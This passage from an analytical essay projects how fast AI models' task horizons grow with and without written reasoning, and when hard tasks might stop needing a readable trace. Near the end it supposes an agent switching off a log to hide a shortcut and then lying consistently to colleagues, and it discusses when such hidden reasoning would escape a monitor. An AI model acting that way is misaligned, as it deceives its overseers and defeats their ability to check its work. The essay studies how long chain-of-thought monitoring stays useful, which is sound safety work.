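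These numbers describe tidy tasks that a program can score. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's own research tasks that take two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of roughly two and a half hours on that work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's benchmark with OpenAI's internal work at 80% reliability. Extrapolating from the benchmark gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts.

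### Setting up the two curves

The projection needs a starting value and a doubling time for each curve. Both can start in September 2026, because both kinds of test covered GPT-6 Astra. With written reasoning, the starting value is 40 hours and the doubling time 3.6 months. Without it, the starting value is 20 minutes, towards the low end of the probable range, and the doubling time is the yearly one that Ward and colleagues measured before Astra. Then

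horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m ÷ doubling time)

A task stops needing a trace, in the sense that the model succeeds half the time without one, when the no-CoT curve reaches the task's length:

months needed = no-CoT doubling time × log₂(task length ÷ no-CoT starting horizon)

For an hour-long task, this is 12 × log₂(60 ÷ 20), or 19 months, which gives April 2028. The formula does not include the with-reasoning horizon, so the no-CoT curve eventually passes any fixed task length as long as it keeps rising.

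Whether the hardest tasks still need text depends on the ratio between the curves, which starts at 40 hours ÷ 20 minutes, or 120. The ratio shrinks only if the no-CoT horizon doubles faster than the with-reasoning horizon. In that case the curves meet after

months to meet = log₂(starting ratio) ÷ (1 ÷ no-CoT doubling time − 1 ÷ with-reasoning doubling time)

### A case where the gap widens

With the measured trends, the ratio doubles about every five months.

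| Date | Horizon with written reasoning | Horizon without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 40 hours | 20 minutes | 120 |
| September 2027 | 400 hours | 40 minutes | 600 |
| September 2028 | 4,100 hours | 80 minutes | 3,000 |

In the last row, models can complete tasks that would take a person about two years of full-time work, and no existing test could confirm that. METR warned in mid-2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The direction of the result is much more reliable than its size. If the with-reasoning horizon slowed to doubling every seven months, as METR had earlier estimated, the ratio would still double about every 17 months.

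Errors in the human times should not reverse it either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, since a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Astra's 40 hours could then be between 17 and 92, and the starting ratio between about 50 and 280. The doubling time could still be biased if METR's stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

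The rough estimate of Astra's no-CoT horizon matters more, because the projected dates for fixed tasks depend on it. The table keeps the yearly doubling and varies only the starting point.

| Astra's no-CoT horizon in September 2026 | One-hour task | Eight-hour task | Forty-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 2029 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 20 minutes | 2028 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 1 hour | 2026 | 2029 | End of 2031 |

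Doubling or halving the starting value moves the projected date by one doubling time, so the uncertainty about Astra alone gives a range of almost three years.

These dates are for a 50% success rate. Astra's horizon for 80% success is about 1.5 minutes, and at one doubling a year it would not reach an hour until the end of 2031. In 2028, a model might therefore complete hour-long tasks half the time without writing out its reasoning, but still need its trace to do them reliably for more than three years afterwards.

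### A case where the gap closes

The gap closes if Astra's jump started a new trend. GPT-5.5 scored 3.0 minutes in the data that ended in April 2026, and Astra scored perhaps 20 minutes about five months later. That is 2.7 doublings, or one every 1.8 months, twice as fast as growth with written reasoning. The date when the curves would meet depends almost entirely on the Astra estimate, which sets both the starting ratio and the new growth rate.

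| Astra's no-CoT horizon | Implied doubling time | Curves meet | Length of task where they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 3.5 months | Not for over a century | Too long to mean anything |
| 20 minutes | 1.8 months | Late 2028 | 5,500 hours |
| 1 hour | 1.2 months | June 2027 | 230 hours |

If Astra's true value is 8 minutes, the two curves rise at almost the same speed, so the gap hardly changes. If it is an hour, the hardest tasks would stop needing text within a year of Astra's release. The published interval for Astra contains both values, so we can't tell from it whether the gap is closing.

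Other evidence counts against the faster versions of the projection. For the curves to meet in late 2028, a model would have to do nearly three years of human work in a single forward pass of about a hundred layers. Nothing in the theory of what transformers can compute makes that plausible for projects whose steps depend on one another. Growth in the no-CoT curve would probably slow long before then unless companies changed the architecture.

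On the fast trend, with the horizon doubling every 1.8 months from 20 minutes, an OpenAI model should have reached about an hour by December 2026. With yearly doubling, it should have reached 24 minutes. The perplexity analysis puts OpenAI's internal model at 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50, which fits the slower trend much better. This is weak evidence, because the model may not be OpenAI's newest and an estimate that relies on the trend in perplexity may miss gains from other sources.

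A single jump changes the long-run average much less. The horizon grew from about a second and a half in 2019 to 20 minutes in September 2026, which is 9.6 doublings, or one roughly every nine months. The average doubling time would be eleven months if Astra's horizon were 8 minutes, and eight months if it were an hour. All three averages are slower than the seven months METR once measured for work with reasoning, and much slower than the recent 3.6 months. The closing case therefore depends on later models repeating Astra's jump.

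The gap could also close because progress on real work turns out to be slow. OpenAI's internal research tasks suggest a starting horizon of two and a half hours with reasoning, which is only 7.5 times the no-CoT horizon. If the with-reasoning horizon for that work doubles every 18 months while the no-CoT horizon doubles every nine, the curves would meet around the start of 2031, on tasks of about 19 hours. The 18-month figure is invented, based on Naam's view that real work improves slowly.

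That length is easier to believe than three years, but the comparison understates how much written reasoning helps. It compares messy research done with reasoning to tidy questions answered without it, and Astra would surely do worse on messy research if it had to answer immediately. Much of that research also depends on running experiments and reading the results, which a model cannot do in a single pass however capable it becomes.

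### If AI speeds up its own development

Both cases assume constant growth rates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR examined Anthropic's progress in November 2026 and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI systems doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

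If the acceleration affects both curves equally, everything in the widening case happens sooner. With each doubling time cut in half, a model starting from 20 minutes would reach hour-long tasks without writing by the middle of 2027, and the ratio would double every two and a half months. The result changes only if one curve gains more than the other. Advances in pretraining of the kind Pachocki expects would help a model in every forward pass, including the ones it uses while writing, so they would raise both curves, though it is unclear by how much each. Better reinforcement learning would probably do more for long tasks done with a written trace.

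### What the curves leave out

A change of architecture would appear as a jump in the no-CoT curve. If a new design doubled the horizon once, the projected date for any fixed task would be one doubling time earlier, or a year in the slow case. If a design passed a hidden state from token to token without limit, testing what the model can answer in one forward pass would no longer measure its unwritten reasoning. If a company builds such a model in March 2027, as the fictional company in *AI 2027* does, the projection will no longer be useful for that company's models.

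The curves measure success rather than the number of words, so they do not show compression. If a successor to Astra needed a trace for the same tasks but wrote a quarter as much, the ratio could still be 120, but a monitor would have far less to read.

The projection's largest omission is that a model may need a trace to complete a task but not for the reasoning an overseer wants to see. An agent on a 40-hour software project might decide to switch off a log to hide a shortcut. The project is far longer than the agent's no-CoT horizon, so the agent will write thousands of words about the code. But deciding to switch off the log might take a person only five minutes, and Astra's no-CoT horizon had already passed five minutes in September 2026, even on the lowest estimate. The formula should therefore use the time a person would need for the incriminating reasoning alone, provided the agent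 can separate it from the rest of the work.

If the two are hard to separate, the longer figure applies. An agent trying to keep its account of the missing log consistent through weeks of questions from colleagues would have to plan each answer and remember what it had told them. That could take hours of dependent reasoning, which would still require text into the 2030s if the yearly trend continues. The projection doesn't show which of these two situations is typical, because the tests behind both curves measure how long a whole task takes a person, not how long the part worth hiding would take.
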